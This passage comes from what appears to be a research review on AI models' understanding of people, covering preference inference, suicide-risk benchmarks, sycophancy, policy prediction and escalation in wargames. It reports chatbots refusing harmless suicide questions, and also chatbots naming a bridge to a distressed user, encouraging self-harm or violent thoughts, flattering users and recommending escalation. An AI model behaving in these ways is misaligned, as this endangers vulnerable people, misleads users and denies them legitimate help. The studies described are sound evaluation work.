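People also make systematic errors, such as ignoring anything far in the future. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with different kinds of error. One simulated person walks around a grid but can see only a few steps ahead, so he goes to a small reward nearby and misses a larger one further away. A system that assumes his errors are random infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming that errors were random harmed the system's estimates of the rewards far more than the irrationality itself did.

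When the system had an accurate model of the kind of error people made, some errors even made their wishes easier to infer. The 70% example suggests how this can happen. A perfectly rational person would pick A every time, whether she preferred it slightly or strongly, so the strength of her preference could not be inferred from her choices.

It is less clear how accurate a system's picture of human error has to be. Skalse and Abate studied systems that assume a slightly wrong discount rate, which measures how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means that two functions rank all ways of acting identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. They proved that even a small error in the discount rate removes any guarantee that the inferred function will be closer than 0.5 to the true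 one. The same is true of a small error about what each action leads to. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that assuming perfectly rational behaviour is even more fragile than assuming random slips.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too proved that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a contrived person who behaves oddly at the moments the system observes. They then assumed, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes anyone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under a formal version of this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

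They also tested the idea with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The system had to infer the landing pad's position from how people flew. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that modeled them as expert pilots got the position wrong. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more realistic.

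Skalse and Abate object that the chocolate assumption is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be tiny even when the inferred preferences are the reverse of the true ones. The difference in tone also arises because Skalse and Abate's worst cases allow any reward function, whereas only one number was unknown in the game. What people want from a doctor or a government is much more complicated than the position of a landing pad, so success in the game offers limited reassurance.

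### What behaviour can't reveal

Even a perfect record of behaviour wouldn't be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all the person's reasoning and biases and turns R into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and for any R there is some p that produces it. Take a woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. The ordinary explanation is that she would like to be rich and misjudges the odds. But her behaviour is equally consistent with some absurd explanations:

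- All she wants is to buy a ticket every Friday, and she is perfectly rational.
- All she wants is to avoid buying one, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.

Watching her for longer won't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict the same behaviour. If a system makes no assumptions about how rational she is, then whatever it does for her, she could have wishes that would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst one available.

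Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the record of behaviour. The ordinary explanation needs a longer program because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite, since reversing both the wishes and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

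Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish what a person wants, so a model could get a perfect score on every social science benchmark that tests predicting behaviour and still be wrong about what people want. Their claim that any sensible explanation of behaviour must be complex is a conjecture, which they support with examples.

People get around the problem with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. For instance, most of us assume that someone who regrets a purchase the next morning shouldn't have made it. These assumptions vary between cultures, and people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from text, because people constantly explain and excuse each other's behaviour in writing.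 This gives it an advantage over a system that only observes behaviour.

### Do models already understand human values?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 was a reason for more optimism about AI safety. The essay was aimed at researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had told a story to illustrate how hard it is to specify what people value. A man wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

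GPT-4 usually understood what people meant. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, it gave answers that Barnett judged nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could state human values clearly enough for a programmer to use its answers as another system's goal, which MIRI had expected to be hard. He didn't argue that GPT-4 cared about those values.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is making the system have those things as its goals. A system could understand what people care about without acting in their interest, as a con artist does with his victim.

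Another critic argued that asking GPT-4 what is good does no more to solve the problem than phoning a stranger to ask. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a model could check every step of another system's plan. Some also asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human values and doesn't hold them. One commenter thought that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but he was unsure whether this would last when users try to trick a model or when a much more powerful system pursues a goal for a long time.

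The benchmark results support Barnett more on models' grasp of common sense than on their grasp of particular people and groups. Most people agree that a rescuer shouldn't throw someone's mother out of a building. A model that gets this right may still be wrong about what a divided public wants, or what people want in a country it has little training data about.

A model can also fail to apply its understanding of people, which is a different problem from lacking that understanding or being indifferent to people. GPT-5 did this on SimpleToM when it blamed characters it had recognised as unaware of the relevant facts. Nothing suggests that the unfairness was deliberate.

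If Yudkowsky is right, improving a model's understanding of people won't make it share their goals. It could even make a badly motivated model more dangerous, because knowing people's weaknesses makes them easier to exploit. But a well-motivated model still needs to understand people, because good intentions alone aren't enough to help them.

### Does understanding come with general ability?

Social understanding might matter for safety but need no special effort if it improves anyway as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks improve in this way. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ability tests, including MMLU, into a single ability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the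 models matched their ranking by ability.

Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's answers match human preferences. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with ability. MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 0.79. The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so these two benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of ability. A company could raise its scores by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

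Tests of social understanding may be misused in the same way. Hu and colleagues report that SimBench scores have a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the MMLU-Pro exam and 0.86 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Science questions have little to do with how people answer surveys, so general ability probably explains much of both correlations. However, the MMLU-Pro correlation is based on only eight models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99.

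A rising score on a social benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a company's safety work is succeeding. Social understanding still matters, just as deaths in childbirth matter even though they tend to fall as countries get richer.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the best models are good enough. Even the best SimBench scores were low enough that Hu and colleagues advise against relying on such simulations where harm could result. An average can also hide abilities that don't reliably improve with the rest, such as predicting answers to divisive questions or opinion in Myanmar. Work on these weaknesses is less likely to duplicate what bigger models will achieve anyway.

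### When the average is right but the spread is wrong

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of a betting company's customers will lose enough in a month to get into serious debt. If losses follow a normal distribution and the danger starts two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of customers will lose that much.

A model predicts the average loss exactly, but the standard deviation of its predictions is only 0.53 times the human one, the lowest ratio among the leading general-purpose models in BehaviorBench. A threshold two human standard deviations above the average is therefore 2/0.53, or 3.77, of the model's standard deviations above it. The model predicts that only 0.008% of customers will pass the threshold, or about 80 in a million, when the real number is about 23,000.

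The table shows how the error grows with the distance from the average. The other two ratios are also from BehaviorBench.

| Threshold above the average | People beyond it | Predicted with 0.93 of the spread | Predicted with 0.70 | Predicted with 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 SD | 15.9% | 14.1% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 2 SD | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.21% | 0.008% |

A company that only wants to forecast its total revenue can ignore the error, because the average is right. A model with the right spread and a slightly wrong average would be better for the regulator. If its average were 0.26 standard deviations too high, it would predict that 4.1% of customers pass the threshold, less than twice the true figure.

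Real gambling losses are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. The model's cautious predictions may be the best available for each customer, but it is a mistake to treat the number of predictions that pass the threshold as the number of customers who will. Asking the model for each customer's chance of passing the threshold avoids this mistake.

### Three tests of relevance

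A safety-relevant judgement is one about people or society on which avoiding harm depends, such as the regulator's estimate. Three questions help to decide whether a benchmark result matters for a judgement like this:

1. Does the score predict how good the judgement will be?
2. Does improving the model's understanding improve the judgement?
3. Is the error large enough to change a decision?

A model's score on a social benchmark may predict good judgement only because stronger models do better at almost everything, so the fairest comparison is between models of similar general ability. If two models do equally well on MMLU-Pro but one is much better at predicting people, researchers could ask both to choose the wording of an evacuation order and see which wording gets more people to leave. Social benchmarks don't always pass this kind of test. In Li and Ji's climate experiments, how realistic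 the answers were was barely related to how accurate the treatment effects were.

To find out whether better understanding causes better judgement, researchers have to change a model's understanding and measure its judgement. The SimpleToM reminders did this and improved models' judgements of characters' behaviour. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they gave their system a more realistic model of the players. But Li and Ji's most realistic prompt usually made predictions of treatment effects worse, so a change that improves a benchmark score can also make a judgement worse.

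Whether an error changes a decision depends on the costs and benefits. Suppose a limit on losses would cost $50,000 to introduce and would prevent $100 of harm for each customer above the threshold. The model predicts 80 such customers, which implies a benefit of $8,000, so a regulator who relied on that prediction would reject the limit. With 23,000 customers above the threshold, the real benefit would be $2.3 million. If the limit cost only $5,000, the regulator would introduce it despite the model's error, because even the predicted benefit would exceed the cost.

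## How well do models judge distress, intent and risk in individuals?

Current models respond well to the clearest cases of danger and safety but less consistently to those in between. Their bad replies often come after they have identified the problem. In several studies, a model recognised distress or wrongdoing and then replied as if it hadn't.

The suicide studies described here compare models' judgements with those of clinicians, not with what later happened to the people concerned. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can predict who will attempt suicide.

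### Questions that could be harmless

Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be a student, a worried parent or a person in danger. Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research institute, and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that someone would use an answer to attempt suicide. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the team then asked 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

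ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini always declined to answer the suicide-related questions that clinicians rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated very low risk. Between these extremes, the ratings poorly predicted whether ChatGPT would answer directly. It did so for 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Gemini was too cautious and declined even to say which US state has the highest suicide rate.

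The perfect result on the most dangerous questions may not reflect much judgement. The published example openly mentions a suicide attempt, so a simple word filter could catch it, but that filter would miss a question about buying an everyday object.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 30 questions to three newer OpenAI models and to Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. The table shows how often each answered directly.

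| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 89–93% | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | About 0% |

GPT-5 followed the clinicians' ratings closely. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. There were only five high-risk questions, though, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

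The paper concludes that Ash adjusted its answers to the risk more appropriately than the other models did. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash was the safest on dangerous questions, but it answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky. A chatbot could avoid all dangerous answers by declining every question, but it would then be no help to the student or the parent.

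The same study tested whether a stated purpose changes how models respond to requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the prompt added that the answer was for a presentation, GPT-5.1's rate of harmful responses about eating disorders rose from 58% to 83%, and GPT-5's rose from 18% to 34%. GPT-5.2's barely changed (54% and 52%). The claim is true for some users, but it is weak evidence of intent because anyone can make it. These rates alone can't show whether GPT-5.2 weighed the stated purpose sensibly or ignored it.

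These results don't show whether the models erred because they misjudged why someone was asking, or because they judged correctly but followed a poor rule about when to answer. Researchers could separate the two by asking each model to rate the risk of a question as well as answer it.

### Rating replies and rating people

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave models SIRI-2, a test often used in training mental health workers. It has 24 remarks by an imagined patient, each with two possible replies. In one remark, the patient doubts that anyone cares whether she lives. One reply reflects her feeling of isolation back to her, and the other asks why she thinks nobody cares. The model rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum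 of the gaps between the model's ratings and those of suicide experts, so lower is better.

| Who rated the replies | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors after suicide training | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors before suicide training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
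| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

These are good results for models from 2024, though the test dates from 1997 and the models may have seen the experts' ratings in training. All three models were too lenient. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the experts' by 0.95 points on average (45.7/48) and were 0.87 points too high on average, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. The two sets of ratings still had a correlation of 0.93. Subtracting a point from each of GPT-4o's ratings would bring them much closer to the experts'. A company that used the unadjusted ratings to check a chatbot's replies would approve too many bad ones.

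McBain and colleagues point out that a model that can rate replies can't necessarily give good ones. Rating replies also differs from judging how much danger a person is in. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Mixtral, an older open model, could judge danger in 100 real conversations from a crisis text line for young people, which four experts had rated. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, which appears to be an earlier analysis of the same conversations, reports that with its best prompt Mixtral identified 44% of the high-risk cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 20 of 100 young people were at high risk, it would flag about 9 of them and 15 of the other 80.

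The review of suicide studies also describes a comparison of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with clinicians who assess US veterans. Together, the models rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. This looks like variance compression, and the people rated too low are the ones who most need help. Noise in the clinicians' own ratings could explain part of the pattern, since a second clinician would also tend to rate the first one's highest and lowest cases less extremely. But noise can't explain why GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

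There is little evidence yet that models' scores on social science benchmarks predict how well they judge distress, intent or risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on both SIRI-2 and SimpleToM, the test of what story characters know and do, but two models are too few to establish a relationship.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested models in the role of a therapist. They described people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 75%. Neither model gave such answers about people with everyday troubles. The models could tell that the descriptions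 concerned mental health, so the stigmatising answers weren't caused by a failure to recognise the conditions.

The questions come from a survey of the American public, so a model that scores higher on predicting surveys could also show more stigma. If many Americans would refuse to work with someone who has schizophrenia, a model that gives the same answer is predicting the public well. A model that acts as a therapist has to separate what people think about a client from how it should treat the client.

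In a second experiment, the researchers wrote ten messages that suggested symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with less than 80% for every model. The models responded appropriately to messages suggesting suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B did so only about 45% of the time when the messages suggested delusions. Five publicly available therapy chatbots responded appropriately around 50% of the time on average.

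In one message, the writer mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York. Given part of a real therapy transcript as context, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then named a bridge. Its referral suggests that it had detected the possible danger, but it still provided the bridge's name. Models made a similar mistake on SimpleToM when they failed to use information they had about a character.

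The delusion results are harder to interpret. In one message, the writer claims to be dead, and the test counts a reply as appropriate only if it says that the writer is alive. No model's reply did. Moore and colleagues think the models probably failed because they agree too readily with users, but the experiment didn't test this. The test also used only ten messages, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models didn't respond more appropriately, so general ability was a poor guide to safety here.

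### Longer conversations

Danger often emerges gradually, so newer tests use whole conversations. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) had 33 models talk with 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns each. Some patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug and alcohol misuse, sometimes several at once, and others were at no risk. Running the models with different prompts and settings gave 125 versions to compare.

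GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, at 96.11. The models almost never made a clear error of clinical judgement, averaging 99.8. They were much weaker at asking about the risk, averaging 79.9 with a low of 22.1. A chatbot may comfort a frightened woman without saying anything wrong, but fail to find out how urgently she needs help because it doesn't ask whether her partner has threatened her.

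Telling models to behave like a therapist mainly helped the weaker ones, and more reasoning did not improve results on average. Some models therefore seem able to ask the right questions but don't do so by default.

GPT-4o, which did the scoring, agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. This comparison favours GPT-4o, because a consensus removes many of the mistakes that individual clinicians make. Clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, so the standard itself is uncertain.

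Real conversations show failures that these high scores don't predict. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. Because the study only included people who reported harm, it can't show how common such replies are among all users. Many of the chats probably also involved older models than the ones at the top of K-Bench.

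Stamatis and colleagues took a random sample of 20,000 conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash's separate safety system had detected 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found real signs of risk in 80, so the safety system had missed at least 80 and the language model had wrongly flagged at least 264. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had directed the user to crisis services. The clinicians didn't read the 19,200 unflagged conversations, so the total number of missed cases is unknown.

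### Do models flatter people because they misread them?

Excessive agreement also affects people who aren't in crisis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the forum's rate of siding with the writer was 0% by design. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, which is high for such posts.

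This agreement changes how people see their conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

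A model might side with the writer because it misunderstands the conflict. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by showing seven models the same post twice, once as a story about someone else to evaluate and once as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it said only that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

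When the writer was the user, models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their judgements that the writer had done wrong. They rarely changed a judgement in the opposite direction. Most models withheld even more criticism when they also learned that the user had been feeling sad, lonely or distressed. GPT-5 withheld 41%, more than the far smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and every other model except Llama, so greater general ability didn't protect against the problem.

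Only the first version asked for an evaluation, so models may have left out some criticism in the second because nobody requested it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) changed less between prompts and found the same tendency. Seven models agreed with an opinion an average of 13.6% more when the prompt presented it as the user's own than when it presented it as someone else's. Misunderstanding the situation can't be the main explanation for either result.

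Models may still misunderstand what users want, and the best evidence that this contributes to sycophancy comes from *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). The researchers asked models what they assumed about users who sought advice, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity linked to these assumptions, the amount of sycophancy changed, which suggests that the assumptions help cause it. The study also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, so a model that has learned from conversations between people may offer comfort to someone who wants an honest opinion.

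Preference training, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, is the other suspected cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before preference training, sycophancy was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

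These results are evidence against preference training as the main cause, but not against training in general. On the test of personal advice, the base models scored between 41% and 53%, and training on example answers raised this to between 75% and 84%. If some of those examples came from chatbots that had already been through preference training, the models could have picked up the effect of people's preferences from them. The results also may not apply to the much larger commercial models.

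Such tests partly measure tact rather than sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote people's comments on the Reddit posts to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still saying the poster was wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the comments' sycophancy scores rose sharply. This criticism applies to the advice test that Yang and colleagues used, which counts emotional validation and indirect language as sycophancy. It applies much less to Li and colleagues' results, which depend on whether the reply implies that the user did wrong.

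Asking a model to be more understanding can make it give in more, but Isley and colleagues also found a partial remedy. If the model first commits to its own judgement of the conflict, it can then be much more tactful without changing that judgement. This suggests that it understood the conflict in the first place.

### When a model plays the vulnerable user

Researchers can't ethically test an unproven chatbot on people in a suicidal crisis, so most long safety tests use a model to play the user. Any mistake this model makes about how people behave becomes part of the test. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient begins with everyday stress and gradually pushes the chatbot towards breaking professional boundaries. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 30 invented users become more distressed on a fixed schedule over 16 turns, though real people may become distressed much less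 predictably.

The best comparisons with real users come from tests of customer service rather than safety. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated or unclear, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

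*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

If simulated patients are also too cooperative, safety tests could miss serious failures. K-Bench scores whether a chatbot asks about risk, but a real patient may dodge the question or lie. One of Ash's users referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which a simulated patient is unlikely to invent. Similarly, a simulated attacker who gives up too easily would make a chatbot look more secure than it is.

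Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found that the wording overlapped substantially. But the real conversations came from studies in which people at risk weren't eligible to continue, so the comparison covers only patients at no risk. It doesn't show how realistic the simulated patients at risk are, and their conversations matter most for safety.

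Unrealistic simulated users are the clearest failure in this section to understand people. Their uniformity resembles the variance compression that BehaviorBench measures, but a model with a better BehaviorBench score wouldn't necessarily play a more realistic patient. OSim-8B, for example, played the user of an AI agent very realistically but was worse than GPT-4.1 at matching people's survey answers.

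## How well do models judge policies and the public?

The best models can usually tell from a short description whether a policy raised or lowered an outcome in a published study, but models rarely recognise when a policy had no clear effect. Models are better than human experts at changing people's minds in text conversations, and they seem to need little understanding of the person to do so.

### Predicting which way a policy works

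A higher minimum wage could reduce employment by making workers more expensive, or support it by giving them more to spend. The effect may differ between places and decades. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the direction of the effect that a particular study found.

Each question names a policy or event and an outcome, and describes the setting. The model chooses one of four answers: the outcome rose, it fell, it showed no statistically significant change, or the results were mixed. The correct answer is the result the study's authors reported from their preferred analysis.

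To build the questions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract cause-and-effect pairs from each paper three times, and kept the pairs it extracted at least twice. They then had three other models score these findings for quality and dropped the weakest 27%. This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 87% of the findings that had passed the quality filter, so some of the tested models' apparent errors may be faults in the data.

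Gemini 3 Flash did best on economics, with 83.9% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on finance, with 83.1%. The 19 models averaged about 68%. Memorization of the papers probably explains little of this accuracy, because models weren't consistently less accurate on papers published after their training.

Models were much worse at recognising when a policy had no clear effect. Averaged across the benchmark's tasks, they were right 78% of the time when the outcome rose and 64% when it fell, but only 19% when the study found no significant effect, which is below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four answers. An official who relied on these answers would often expect an effect that the study did not find.

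However, a study can miss a real effect because it has too few participants. A model that answers "rose" may then be marked wrong even though the policy did cause a rise. The models in Vivalt's study could also answer that an effect was probably tiny, which the four options don't allow. Asking for an effect's size and a range is therefore safer than asking only for its direction.

### Evidence from somewhere else

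Officials often have to rely on a study from another country. 415 of the questions included the result of a related study. For example, one included the finding that larger subsidies led more people to take up insurance in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and the model had to predict the effect of subsidies in an American insurance exchange.

| Result of the related study | Accuracy without seeing it | Accuracy after seeing it |
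|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct answer (291 questions) | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| Different from the correct answer (124 questions) | 55.8% | 44.3% |
| All questions | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models too readily apply findings to places where those findings don't hold. The fall in the second row doesn't prove this by itself. Related studies agreed 70% of the time, so any forecaster who sensibly leans towards them will do worse on the exceptions. The last row is better evidence, because overall accuracy didn't rise, though a useful clue should have raised it.

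Models also tended to follow the related study when the researchers had replaced its result with a false one, and their average accuracy fell below 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled much less often, correctly answering 80.6% of the exceptions and 87.7% of the questions with false results.

Human experts can make the same mistake. Three economists answered ten questions of each type. They scored higher than the commercial models on the exceptions (47% compared with 36%) but lower when the related result was false (23% compared with 50%). These figures are only a rough guide because there were so few questions.

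### Do the errors lean left or right?

A follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), looked for findings that people with different economic views would have predicted differently. Without seeing the results, four models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The study's result matched one of the two in 878 of these, the pro-intervention expectation in 507 and the pro-market expectation in 371.

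Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the result matched the pro-intervention view.

| Model | Result matches pro-intervention view | Result matches pro-market view |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 commercial models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

The average gap was 20 points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade.

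These gaps exaggerate the lean, because even an unbiased forecaster would show a gap. Suppose a forecaster knows half the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the pro-intervention answer 58% of the time because 58% of the results go that way. It will be right on 79% of the pro-intervention results and 71% of the pro-market ones. This 8-point gap is about the same as the commercial models', even though the forecaster errs equally often in both directions.

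Counting the errors in each direction avoids this problem. For every 100 errors, commercial models made on average about 2 more that leaned towards intervention than towards the market, and open models made about 7 more. The lean is clear in some open models, such as Qwen3-8B (17 more), but some of the newest commercial models lean the other way. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 10 more errors towards the market than towards intervention. Lee and colleagues also tested the base versions of two Qwen models. Those versions' errors hardly leaned at all, so much of the lean seems to come from post-training.

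A small lean in a model's answer is hard for a user to notice. Someone who asks whether a minimum wage reduces employment will probably take the answer as a summary of the evidence, not as an opinion.

Published findings are also an imperfect standard for measuring bias. The 58% figure partly reflects which questions economists study and which results journals accept. If journals prefer results that favour intervention, a model that corrects for this preference will look biased towards the market.

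### Advice in an international crisis

A government in a crisis might ask a model what to do or how the other side will react. A good answer to the first question depends partly on values and acceptable risks. The second requires a prediction about people, and a model can be good at one kind of question and bad at the other.

Tests of crisis decisions have mostly measured what models do or recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models acted for countries in simulations. Except for GPT-4, they seldom tried to de-escalate, even in neutral scenarios. People in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that the models behaved this way because writing on international relations concentrates on how conflicts escalate.

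The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models did. Models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. This looks like bias if the recommendations are read as advice. The models may instead have been predicting what each country would do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether such predictions are accurate.

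The simulations by Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing predictions. In them, GPT-4o underestimated how much more suspicious real groups become after a military incident kills someone. A model that was too ready to escalate and also underestimated other people's suspicion would be a dangerous adviser, because it might recommend a show of force without expecting the other side to see it as a threat. The evidence for these two faults comes from different models, all from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show that any current model has both.

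### Simulated polls and consultations

Companies already sell simulations of the public, including Imam's, which simulates European populations, and Simile, which grew out of the interview study of 1,052 Americans. Simulated polls appeal to governments because they cost very little and take minutes.

Accuracy can differ greatly between models. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested how well four models could predict what people in 125 countries think about others' willingness to act on climate change. Claude's predictions were off by 5.4 percentage points on average, Llama's by 6.7, GPT's by 13.2 and Gemini's by 15.5. The prompts included people's own willingness to act. Reversing this information made every model less accurate, so the models were using it and not just recalling results.

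The majority view is hardest to predict when the public is closely divided. Claude Fable 5.2 predicts a population's answers about as accurately as a random sample of 23 people. If 52% of the public supported a new road charge, a sample of 23 would show a majority against it about 42% of the time, compared with about 10% for a poll of 1,000. If 60% supported the charge, the sample of 23 would still show a majority against it about 16% of the time.

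Models are less accurate about groups defined by how religious they are and about people in Africa and Latin America. They also portray the members of most groups as more alike than they are. These errors could do the most harm to groups whose views differ from the majority's.

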